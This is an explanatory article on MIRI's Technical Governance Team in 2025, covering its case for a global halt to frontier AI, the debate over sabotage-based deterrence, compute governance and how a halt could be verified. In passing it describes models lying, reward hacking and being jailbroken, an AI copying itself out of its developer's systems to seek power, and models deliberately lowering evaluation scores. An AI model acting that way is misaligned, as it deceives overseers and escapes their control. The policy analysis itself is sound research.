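# MIRI's Technical Governance Team in 2025: the case for a halt to frontier AI, how to verify one, and a draft treaty

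## The team, its aim and the ideas it works with

The Technical Governance Team is a small research group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies how governments could control, and above all stop, the development of advanced AI. In 2025 the team argued that the world should prepare for a halt, meaning a global, enforced moratorium on developing and deploying the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, possibly for decades. It worked out what technology and institutions a halt would need, advised the US government, and published a draft international agreement in November. The team does not think the United States or China is ready to sign such an agreement.

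### How MIRI came to favour a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim, nearly the opposite of its present one, was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Alignment remained its main concern for about two decades, and much of the work was mathematical. MIRI's *Research* includes a paper on corrigibility (designing a system so that it does not resist correction or shutdown) and another on an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and refines them over time.

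From late 2020 MIRI scaled this research back because its leaders no longer had much hope in it. According to Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI began turning to policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, wrote that MIRI made the change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI until someone found another way.

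That hope rested on the public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. That December Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI risk, which Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's leaders still considered success through policy very unlikely, but more likely than success through any other plan they knew of.

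In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. As a smaller step in the meantime, it asked governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", the means to carry out a shutdown if they later decide on one. MIRI holds that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, but that people should build it only once they know how to do so safely.

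One person at MIRI disagreed with the new balance of work. They thought MIRI still had most to offer through research, and wanted more technical work to support safety standards and regulation. The Technical Governance Team does fairly similar work.

### The Technical Governance Team

Lisa Thiergart, who had joined MIRI as research manager in summer 2023, founded the team in February 2024. In April its only members were Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year. The team's original remit, more modest than a worldwide halt, was to examine the weaknesses of Responsible Scaling Policies (AI companies' own commitments to add safeguards as their models become more capable), look for better safety standards, and answer consultations by government bodies. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* groups the work under four goals: international coordination,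 security at AI developers, regulation, and ensuring that dangerous development could be shut down if there were broad international agreement to do so.

The team's work in 2024 fits that remit. MIRI's *Our Work* lists nine publications for the year, and six are comments on documents from US agencies or senators. Two more cover evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out what a model can do, and explain how little those tests can guarantee. The ninth is the best guide to what followed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a long report that Thiergart and Aaron Scher published in November 2024, discusses how one country could check that another was keeping its promises about AI.

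Thiergart no longer leads the team. Its 2025 work came mainly from Barnett, Scher, David Abecassis and Brian Abeyta, who share equal credit for the November agreement. According to MIRI, Barnett has a master's degree in physics and joined in December 2022 to work on alignment. Scher studied psychology, did independent alignment research and joined the team in July 2024. Abecassis was lead designer of the strategy game Teamfight Tactics before studying US–China competition under Thiergart, and is the sole author of an April essay on deterrence. Barnett and Scher state that their May research agenda gives the views of the team, not those of MIRI as a whole.

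The team's research is part of a larger campaign. MIRI's communications staff try to persuade the public and policymakers that superintelligent AI would be deadly, and the governance researchers try to work out what a persuaded government could do. MIRI presented both kinds of work together in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which became a New York Times bestseller, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, every human being will die. At the same time, MIRI put a tentative draft treaty on the book's website, which the team had helped write and later developed into the November agreement.

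In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) begin with the book's claim, but their case for an agreement doesn't require the book's near-certainty. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and they expect some governments to want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or terrorists misusing AI.

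### The premise

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher believe developers are on course to build it, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s, with little understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to steer them. They expect that building ASI soon would lead to "loss of control" unless someone finds a way to prevent it. AI systems would disempower humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with its interests, probably ending in human extinction. They also worry about misuse, war between great powers, and a permanent authoritarian regime.

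Scher and colleagues trace the technical side of the worry to how developers build current AI systems. An automated training process adjusts a model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and the model's behaviour emerges from them rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Researchers can sometimes find features in the weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs. But they cannot say with confidence why a model made a given choice or how it will act in situations unlike its training, and they cannot give it a chosen goal by editing the weights.

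As evidence, the authors point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still "jailbreak" models by wording a request so that the model gives an answer its developer meant to prevent. Models also lie to users and "reward hack", or exploit a loophole to score well on a task without doing it as intended. The step from these faults to extinction depends on two further claims, that alignment becomes harder as systems become more capable and that a serious failure at superhuman level would leave nobody able to fix it. The authors add that AI could take over AI research and so go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. They therefore want development to stop before AI can automate that research.

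The team does not defend this premise at length in either document and refers readers to earlier work. Other researchers dispute it, and it is unclear how much of the programme would still make sense without it, since an expensive moratorium lasting decades is hard to justify on the milder risks alone.

### Why compute is the handle

Governments that want to stop dangerous AI development need something they can find and control. Developers need skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. "Compute" means both the specialised chips that run AI and the amount of calculation done on them. Published data and algorithms are easy to copy, and controlling people soon conflicts with civil liberties. "Compute governance" starts from the fact that chips are physical objects.

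Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, identified four useful properties of compute:

- Detectability. Frontier AI needs thousands of chips in one place, and they draw a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking.
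- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. Ideas are different: in the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- Quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can measure talent nearly so well.
- A concentrated supply chain. As of early 2024 one company, TSMC in Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

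Barnett and Scher cite the paper for detectability, quantifiability and the concentrated supply chain, and add a fourth reason, that advanced training needs many chips. Detectability has limits that matter a great deal for a halt. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. An inspector who found it still would not know what its chips were computing, which is why so much of the team's work concerns verification. MIRI's team asks far more of compute governance than Sastry and colleagues, who did not propose a moratorium. They described possible uses of compute governance without prescribing any, disagreed among themselves about which were desirable, and advised leaving small-scale computing alone.

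Training and inference need different controls, so it matters which one the chips are doing. Training changes a model's weights, while inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training runs are usually measured by their total floating-point operations (FLOP), in effect the number of arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips average half that speed, a run of this size would take about nine days on 10,000 of them, three months on 1,000, and 16 years on 16. A ban on large training runs can therefore concentrate on large clusters.

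Inference is harder to control than training. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a single copy of a frontier model might run on a few dozen chips, although inference for millions of users takes more computing in total than training does. Once a dangerous model's weights have leaked, a small group with modest hardware could use it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop such models from being trained at all, since controls on inference would have to be much more invasive. But they concede that an agreement focused on training could be weakened by a change that began with OpenAI's o-series of "reasoning" models: developers now also get better results by using more compute for inference.

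Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem for the long run. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the number of operations required falls by a factor of three each year. If training a dangerous model in a given time now requires 10,000 chips, at that rate it would require about 41 after five years and less than one after nine. A halt meant to last for decades would therefore eventually require monitoring consumer computers, which they regard as perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable.

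The trend may not hold. Barnett and Scher note that new ideas could become harder to find. They also ask how far researchers depend on large amounts of compute to test ideas, because if they do, limits on chips would slow algorithmic progress too. Progress could also speed up without much warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Controls on compute could also weaken if developers learn to spread training across many small sites or countries build their own chip industries. Barnett and Scher call compute a useful point of control for now, with no guarantee that it will remain one. The team's proposals therefore favour acting early and would restrict some AI research as well as chips. The limits on research are probably the hardest part of the programme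 to accept.

### The publications of 2025

The team's main publications of the year were these, with dates from its research list and from the blog on which MIRI posts the team's shorter pieces:

- 14 March: a response to the US government's request for information on its AI Action Plan, covering government capacity, export controls, verification research and international coordination.
- 11 April: *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis's essay on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal that states deter each other's destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.
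- 1 May: *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, in which Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios and list about 400 research questions.
- 14 May: a comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, a US framework for controlling exports of AI chips.
- June: the verification report of November 2024, now on a preprint server.
- 13 July: two workshop papers, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.
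- 3 September: *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, on the legal challenges that AI regulation could face in US courts.
- 7 November: a comment welcoming the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal.
- 18 November: the draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues, with companion posts over the following week on its training limits, secret projects and countries that refuse to join.
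- 24 December: *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a blog post with a new analysis that puts one kind of algorithmic progress far above earlier expectations.

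## Spring 2025: doubts about sabotage and the call for an off switch

### How sabotage is meant to deter

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a way to hold back superintelligence that did not depend on a treaty. Its authors, all from outside MIRI, were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper starts from the position of a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, and a state that knows this should hesitate to start one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction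 of the nuclear age.

A state could escalate its attacks on a rival's AI project in steps. It would begin by spying on the rival's developers. It might then turn to covert sabotage, with insiders tampering with training data or hackers quietly degrading a training run. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have few good ways to protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and a buried one could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

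The authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", AI research and development that runs without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

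Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers, but that it has to be maintained. They want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, build data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from terrorists and pariah states, and use the threat of attack to demand inspections. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They write that a treaty would be "toothless" without verification, and that some states would break it if they faced no threat of force. This directly challenges MIRI's programme, and the team's work on verification tries to answer the first of these two objections.

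### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis responded in April with *Refining MAIM*, part of a MIRI series in which staff speak only for themselves. He argues that MAIM threatens the wrong thing at the wrong time. He does not object to force as such, and opens with Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, which said that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also agrees that states will respond if a rival is building superintelligence.

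To show this he draws on the literature on deterrence, especially the work of Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, and lists seven conditions that a deterrent should meet. They fall into three groups:

- Red lines. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line, the deterring state can monitor the line, and it can communicate the line clearly.
- Credible threats. The deterring state has the capability to carry out its threat, and the will.
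- Costs and gains. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain, and the rival responds to costs and benefits at all.

Abecassis finds MAIM weakest on its red lines. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define one precisely, so he uses Hendrycks's later example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks expected this to take months, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it. Abecassis notes that others think it could go too fast for that. Even if it takes months, a state that waits for automated research to begin is reacting as late as it possibly can. A company may legitimately use AI to write software autonomously, and the step from there to automating AI research is short. Developers could also take that step gradually, so that no single week's progress seemed to justify an attack.

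Moving the line back to models that could automate research creates other difficulties. Capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that a company trains to program better will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies.

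The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar problem. Participants were divided on whether red lines for autonomous research would work, and even supporters found them hard to put into practice. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk that prompted it.

Hendrycks and colleagues would solve the monitoring problem with inspections, which states would demand under threat of attack. Abecassis calls this circular. A state's threat to attack is credible only if it can tell when a rival has crossed the line, but under this plan it couldn't tell until the threat had already secured inspections. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something other than the suspect project, such as ordinary AI services or targets outside AI. He regards that as unprecedented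 blackmail that states would have good reason to resist.

MAIM is supposed to work mainly through deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the punishment would outweigh the benefits of success. But developers track a model's performance closely during training, and if someone corrupts a run, they can go back to the last good version. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of a cyberattack destroying equipment, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across different buildings under different operators, who can switch off the power when they notice an attack. It would also be hard to hit every site with missiles, and a government might not dare to use them.

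In the two war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. He had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits the sample is small, and the outcome of a game depends heavily on what its designers assume.

If sabotage only delays a project, the last two conditions are doubtful as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes winning as permanent dominance and losing as subjugation or death. The threat of delay is a weak deterrent when the stakes are that high, so states would drift towards punishment, which is more likely to escalate. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders often avoid risk and might give up a project with a high chance of expensive failure. Uncertainty could make them cautious or lead them to strike first.

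He proposes instead drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see than a research programme, and a state that lacks chips cannot simply restart from its last saved version. The drawback is that the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Abecassis does not test this idea against his own seven conditions, and it would not meet all of them easily. An early line is better on monitoring and denial. But a chip factory is not a threat by itself, so a government would find it harder to justify attacking one, and the rival would give up far more ordinary economic growth. The researcher's point about concrete lines applies here too, because it is hard to tell from a count of chips what anyone intends to do with them. An early line therefore needs some consent from the countries it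 binds, which makes deterrence similar to a treaty.

### The defenders' reply and later analysis

In September, two of MAIM's defenders, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replied to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They respond to several groups, including analysts at RAND, and name Abecassis three times. They answer the worry that governments lack the foresight to act by saying that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Abecassis had put little emphasis on that worry, so the answer does little to weaken his case.

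Their reply on the speed of a recursion bears on it more directly. They say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, and that if this proves too optimistic, the inspections MAIM would bring could support earlier red lines with more room for error. They thus concede that earlier lines may be necessary, but they assume the inspections that Abecassis thought MAIM could not obtain. They don't address the charge of circularity by name. They come closest when they say that security at most AI companies is lax, so states could begin with what their spies can see and agree on inspections later, an approach that might work for as long as security stays lax.

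They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. This is a fair answer to critics who want every threshold written down in advance. But it doesn't address how to monitor whether a rival has crossed a line, which worried Abecassis at least as much as how to communicate one.

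Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the limits of sabotage partly by changing their claim. They say MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They add that states could block the fragile supply chain for AI hardware for months or years. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. MAIM could plausibly give states that time, but this is a weaker claim than the one Abecassis was testing.

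In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also expect MAIM to be temporary, because they think better hardware and algorithms will undermine it. They add that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, which makes it dangerous if one of them has not heard of it.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates two claims that the debate had run together. Descriptive MAIM is a forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will stop one country from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the judgement that a slow, joint development under such threats is the safest likely path, so that people should try to bring it about. Taking the US as the leader and China as the saboteur, he breaks the forecast into three steps:

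- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone has superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China sabotages American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the US backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60%).

These multiply to about 25%. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and six months is short compared with a halt that might need to last decades. The normative claim depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard alignment is, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Delaney thinks verification research is worthwhile whichever side is right, and MAIM's defenders and its critics at MIRI agree on that point.

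Some strategists would rather lower the stakes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, whose work supplied much of Abecassis's framework, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, want to make the AI industry resilient enough that there is less to gain from conflict (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Their approach tries to avoid disrupting American technical progress, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the progress itself is the danger.

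### The off switch and the three stages of a halt

Barnett and Scher take that last view in the research agenda of 1 May. They want an eventual halt, but for now they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open. Their "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could allow different responses to different threats, such as terrorists misusing AI or an AI system out of control.

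The team thinks it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to, and that people who doubt the extinction argument should still want the switch for other emergencies. This is the most persuasive part of the agenda, although building the switch has drawbacks, since it means monitoring chips and giving somebody the power to shut down data centres. The team acknowledges that a government could abuse this power and that false alarms would be expensive, and it relies on careful design and shared control to limit the danger.

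They divide a halt into three stages. The first, acute risk mitigation, deals with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Such an event might persuade governments to act, if people survived it. The world could skip this stage by halting before such an emergency.

A short-term pause of months to years would follow. If the US had a large enough lead, it could pause alone, which would show other countries that it took the danger seriously and give it time to negotiate. With a small lead, it would have to stop together with China. Governments would use the pause to prepare a long-term moratorium, which would have to be global and could last for decades or longer. Some AI work would continue, such as work on narrow systems for biology and medicine. The moratorium would end only when people had justified confidence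 that they could develop advanced AI without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that point.

The 400 or so research questions take up much of the document, and the authors mark questions covering roughly 40% of the projects as especially important. The questions include whether a US president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what powers; how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as the H100 in secret; and how far AI capabilities can spread before an off switch stops being possible. So many basic questions were still open in May 2025 that the off switch was far from being a design.

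### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare the halt with three other futures. In a US national project, the government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Light-touch is roughly the present arrangement, with companies in charge and little regulation. Threat of sabotage is their more general version of MAIM. They rate each future for the risk of four kinds of catastrophe, including "lock-in", which means a lasting bad order such as a global authoritarian regime.

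| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, based mainly on their descriptions of each scenario rather than on a model or survey. The halt gets "mid" for lock-in because somebody has to control the world's computing power. The authors also note that a halt is difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy", since it leaves open how humanity would eventually go on to develop the technology.

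The comparison favours the halt in one respect, because the halt's low risk ratings assume that it works. The difficulty of achieving one is mentioned in the text but not counted in the ratings. For the national project, by contrast, the comparison lists seven ways to fail, including losing the lead to China and a seizure of power at home. A halt that some countries evaded, or that collapsed after ten years, would deserve worse ratings.

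The agenda is more open on sabotage than Abecassis's essay. It expresses considerable uncertainty about whether a sabotage regime would be stable. States would have to detect and disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded. Security at AI companies would have to keep out terrorists but be weak enough for foreign spies to get in. States could improve the odds by letting each other monitor AI projects and by dismantling some data centres and chip factories, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. With enough such changes, the agenda notes, the regime would look much like an off switch. Even then, two powers that no longer feared each other might still build superintelligence for the money and lose control of it.

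MIRI's April 2026 *Summary*, a plain-language version of the agenda, keeps the same ranking and says the world is still in the light-touch scenario. It expresses somewhat more confidence than the original about lock-in, and calls the risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together.

### How much rests on the premise

In an appendix, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute. They assume that AI progress will be fast and alignment hard, that countries can agree on a halt and enforce it, and that defences will often fail against AI-assisted weapons. They also assume that nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned system would kill everyone whichever country built it. They say their plans would change if these assumptions were substantially wrong.

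Some of the argument would still hold. Without the column for loss of control, the halt still has the best ratings in the table, and the national project still scores "high" for war and lock-in. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose an American race partly because a rival might overtake the US or the race might start a war. They also see little sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. These are reasons to avoid a race, but the case for a halt lasting decades still rests mainly on the danger of losing control.

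The philosopher William MacAskill thinks MIRI overstates that danger. In an exchange after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, he put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40%, and his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He thinks a risk of this size calls for many partial measures, technical and political, including ways to slow AI down once it starts speeding up its own development. He also thinks each generation of AI could help people align the next. He considered a global ban extremely unlikely and worried it might do harm, for example by giving slower developers time to catch up or persuading people that the problem is hopeless.

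Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that people racing ahead with the help of weaker AIs would make almost no progress on alignment. He argued that a gradual approach does not remove the difficulty, because tests on a system too weak to take over reveal little about what it will do once it can. He compared relying on such tests to giving a general one new soldier a day and concluding from the general's good behaviour so far that he will never attempt a coup. He added that MacAskill's plan needs several disputed assumptions to hold at once, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, and that nobody should accept such odds if they can stop.

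MacAskill answered that the book had argued for near-certain doom, not a 10% risk, and that he still saw no reason to be confident that every partial effort would fall short. He has a point about the book, but less of one about the team, whose case does not need near-certainty. Bensinger's analogy explains why good behaviour in present systems is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is nearly certain.

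The two sides are closer on the off switch than on the halt. MacAskill said it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down later, and he denied opposing government monitoring of compute. He also leaned, without much confidence, towards thinking that faster progress now is mildly good, partly because it would alert society sooner. Someone with that view could help to build the switch and then oppose using it for years. Barnett and Scher leave open the question of when to use it, but they warn that humanity loses if governments wait too long.

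## Verification, technical readiness and US policy

The team began working on verification before Hendrycks and colleagues called a treaty without it toothless. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state would spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, and they want checks strong enough to make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. They also assume worldwide political will similar to that in the US after the September 11 attacks.

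Scher and Thiergart's main finding is that access can often substitute for technology. Foreign inspectors could start checking almost at once if a state let them into its data centres, but checks that protect the state's secrets would need better hardware, which is years away. The analysis covers three example goals, chosen to illustrate the methods and not presented as an ideal treaty. The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates from late 2024.

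| Goal | Low-technology route | Route that needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI chips | Inspectors, chip counts and cameras. Under a year. Foreigners enter data centres. | Chips that report their own location. 2–4 years. Reveals only a rough position. |
| Rule out a large training run | Limits on the data links between groups of chips. Under a year. Physical access, but no code. | Re-running samples of the work. 1–5 years. Code and weights enter a shared facility. |
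| Certify model evaluations | Inspectors watch the tests. Under a year. They may see sensitive code. | Sealed processing areas on chips. 1–4 years. Reveals little if the chips are secure. |

### Tracking chips

Each country would declare its AI data centres and keep a registry of the chips in them. Inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to move chips between visits. The START nuclear treaty set a precedent for such continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres, because there are tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Chips already sold are harder to track, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record.

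Alternatively, a chip could report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply, which would show the farthest away the chip could be. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect such a key from a major state. More secure chips would take at least two years to develop and over a year more to replace most of those in use. It might be quicker to enclose existing chips in tamper-proof boxes, each with a small secure processor. The boxes could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Both governments would still need to be confident that nobody had built a hidden weakness into them.

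### Ruling out a large training run

Checking what chips are doing is harder, since training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator shows that permitted work used so much of the chips' time that too little was left for a banned run. For example, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's takes about 2.2 million H100-hours at half speed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so its operator would have to account for about 5 million of them to rule out such a run there.

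Inspectors may not be able to read all the code, because a government might guard it as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The early option that Scher and Thiergart find most promising is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer text prompts, which need little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that chips share in a big training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. However, the slow links might hinder permitted work with images or video, and advances in distributed training could make them less effective.

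With more development, operators could log their chips' work, and a data centre that both sides trusted could re-run parts of it and report only whether the results matched. Secure processors beside the chips could also monitor the work directly, which Scher and Thiergart put two to five years away. Chips that could only do inference would remove much of the problem. MIRI noted in March 2026 that the market for inference chips had grown, but that a determined state might still train models on them, so designers would have to deliberately design them to prevent it.

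### Certifying evaluations

A country that relies on another's safety tests needs to know that the tested model is the one in use. Neither side will want to reveal its model weights or its test questions. The technical solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the model's weights and code during the test and again when the model is in use, and an inspector checks whether the two match. In 2024 Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks.

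A secure test can still understate a model's capabilities, because the developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the score. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could expose violations that narrow technical checks would miss, and governments could arrange both within a year.

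Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, though they say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first. Verifying an agreement before that research is done would require governments to accept a great deal of intrusion.

### The Oxford report

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that governments will be less open. Harack, Trager and their many co-authors, including Scher, expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, and they want verification that could cover that work without exposing it. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

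On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need simple verification devices in data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre to process sensitive information privately. They are less hopeful about other agreements. Their answer on whether states could jointly detect AI emergencies changes only from "no" to "maybe" over the five years, and they expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify.

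The two reports recommend similar verification mechanisms. They disagree about what can be verified today, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a state would reveal. Rivals who distrust each other would probably behave more as Harack and colleagues assume, which is a problem for MIRI's team. If superintelligence could arrive in the 2020s, five years may be too long to wait.

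### What a halt would need

Verification is only part of a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could contribute to a halt and grades the technological readiness of each. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

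| Group | High | Medium | Low | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | 3 | 1 | 1 | Periodic data-centre inspections (high) |
| Chip manufacturing | 2 | 2 | 1 | Verifiably shutting down factories (high) |
| Compute monitoring | 2 | 3 | 3 | Monitoring or restricting consumer computers (low) |
| Non-compute monitoring | 4 | 2 | 1 | Protected channels for whistleblowers (high) |
| Limiting proliferation | 2 | 2 | 2 | Securing model weights (medium) |
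| Research | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tracking key researchers (high) |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 8 | |

The grades don't account for politics, so espionage, tracking researchers and closing chip factories all rate "high", although few governments would agree to them easily. The "low" group includes remote location tracking, monitoring built into chips and automated auditors that could protect privacy. The least intrusive tools therefore tend to be the least ready, and a government that wanted a halt soon would have to use the more intrusive ones.

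Barnett and colleagues match the measures to five plans, three from other authors and two new. *A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence for two decades through national licensing and a treaty. *Keep the Future Human* relies on limits enforced by hardware and on stricter legal liability. *Superintelligence Strategy* is the source of MAIM.

The "last-minute wake-up" applies if leaders do nothing until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then monitor compute worldwide and strictly limit training. They could let approved work continue if good verification tools existed by then, but otherwise they might have to switch chips off altogether. Because dangerous models might already exist, governments might also have to control inference, ban some research and keep the most capable models from spreading. If such models had already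 spread, the controls could extend to consumer computers.

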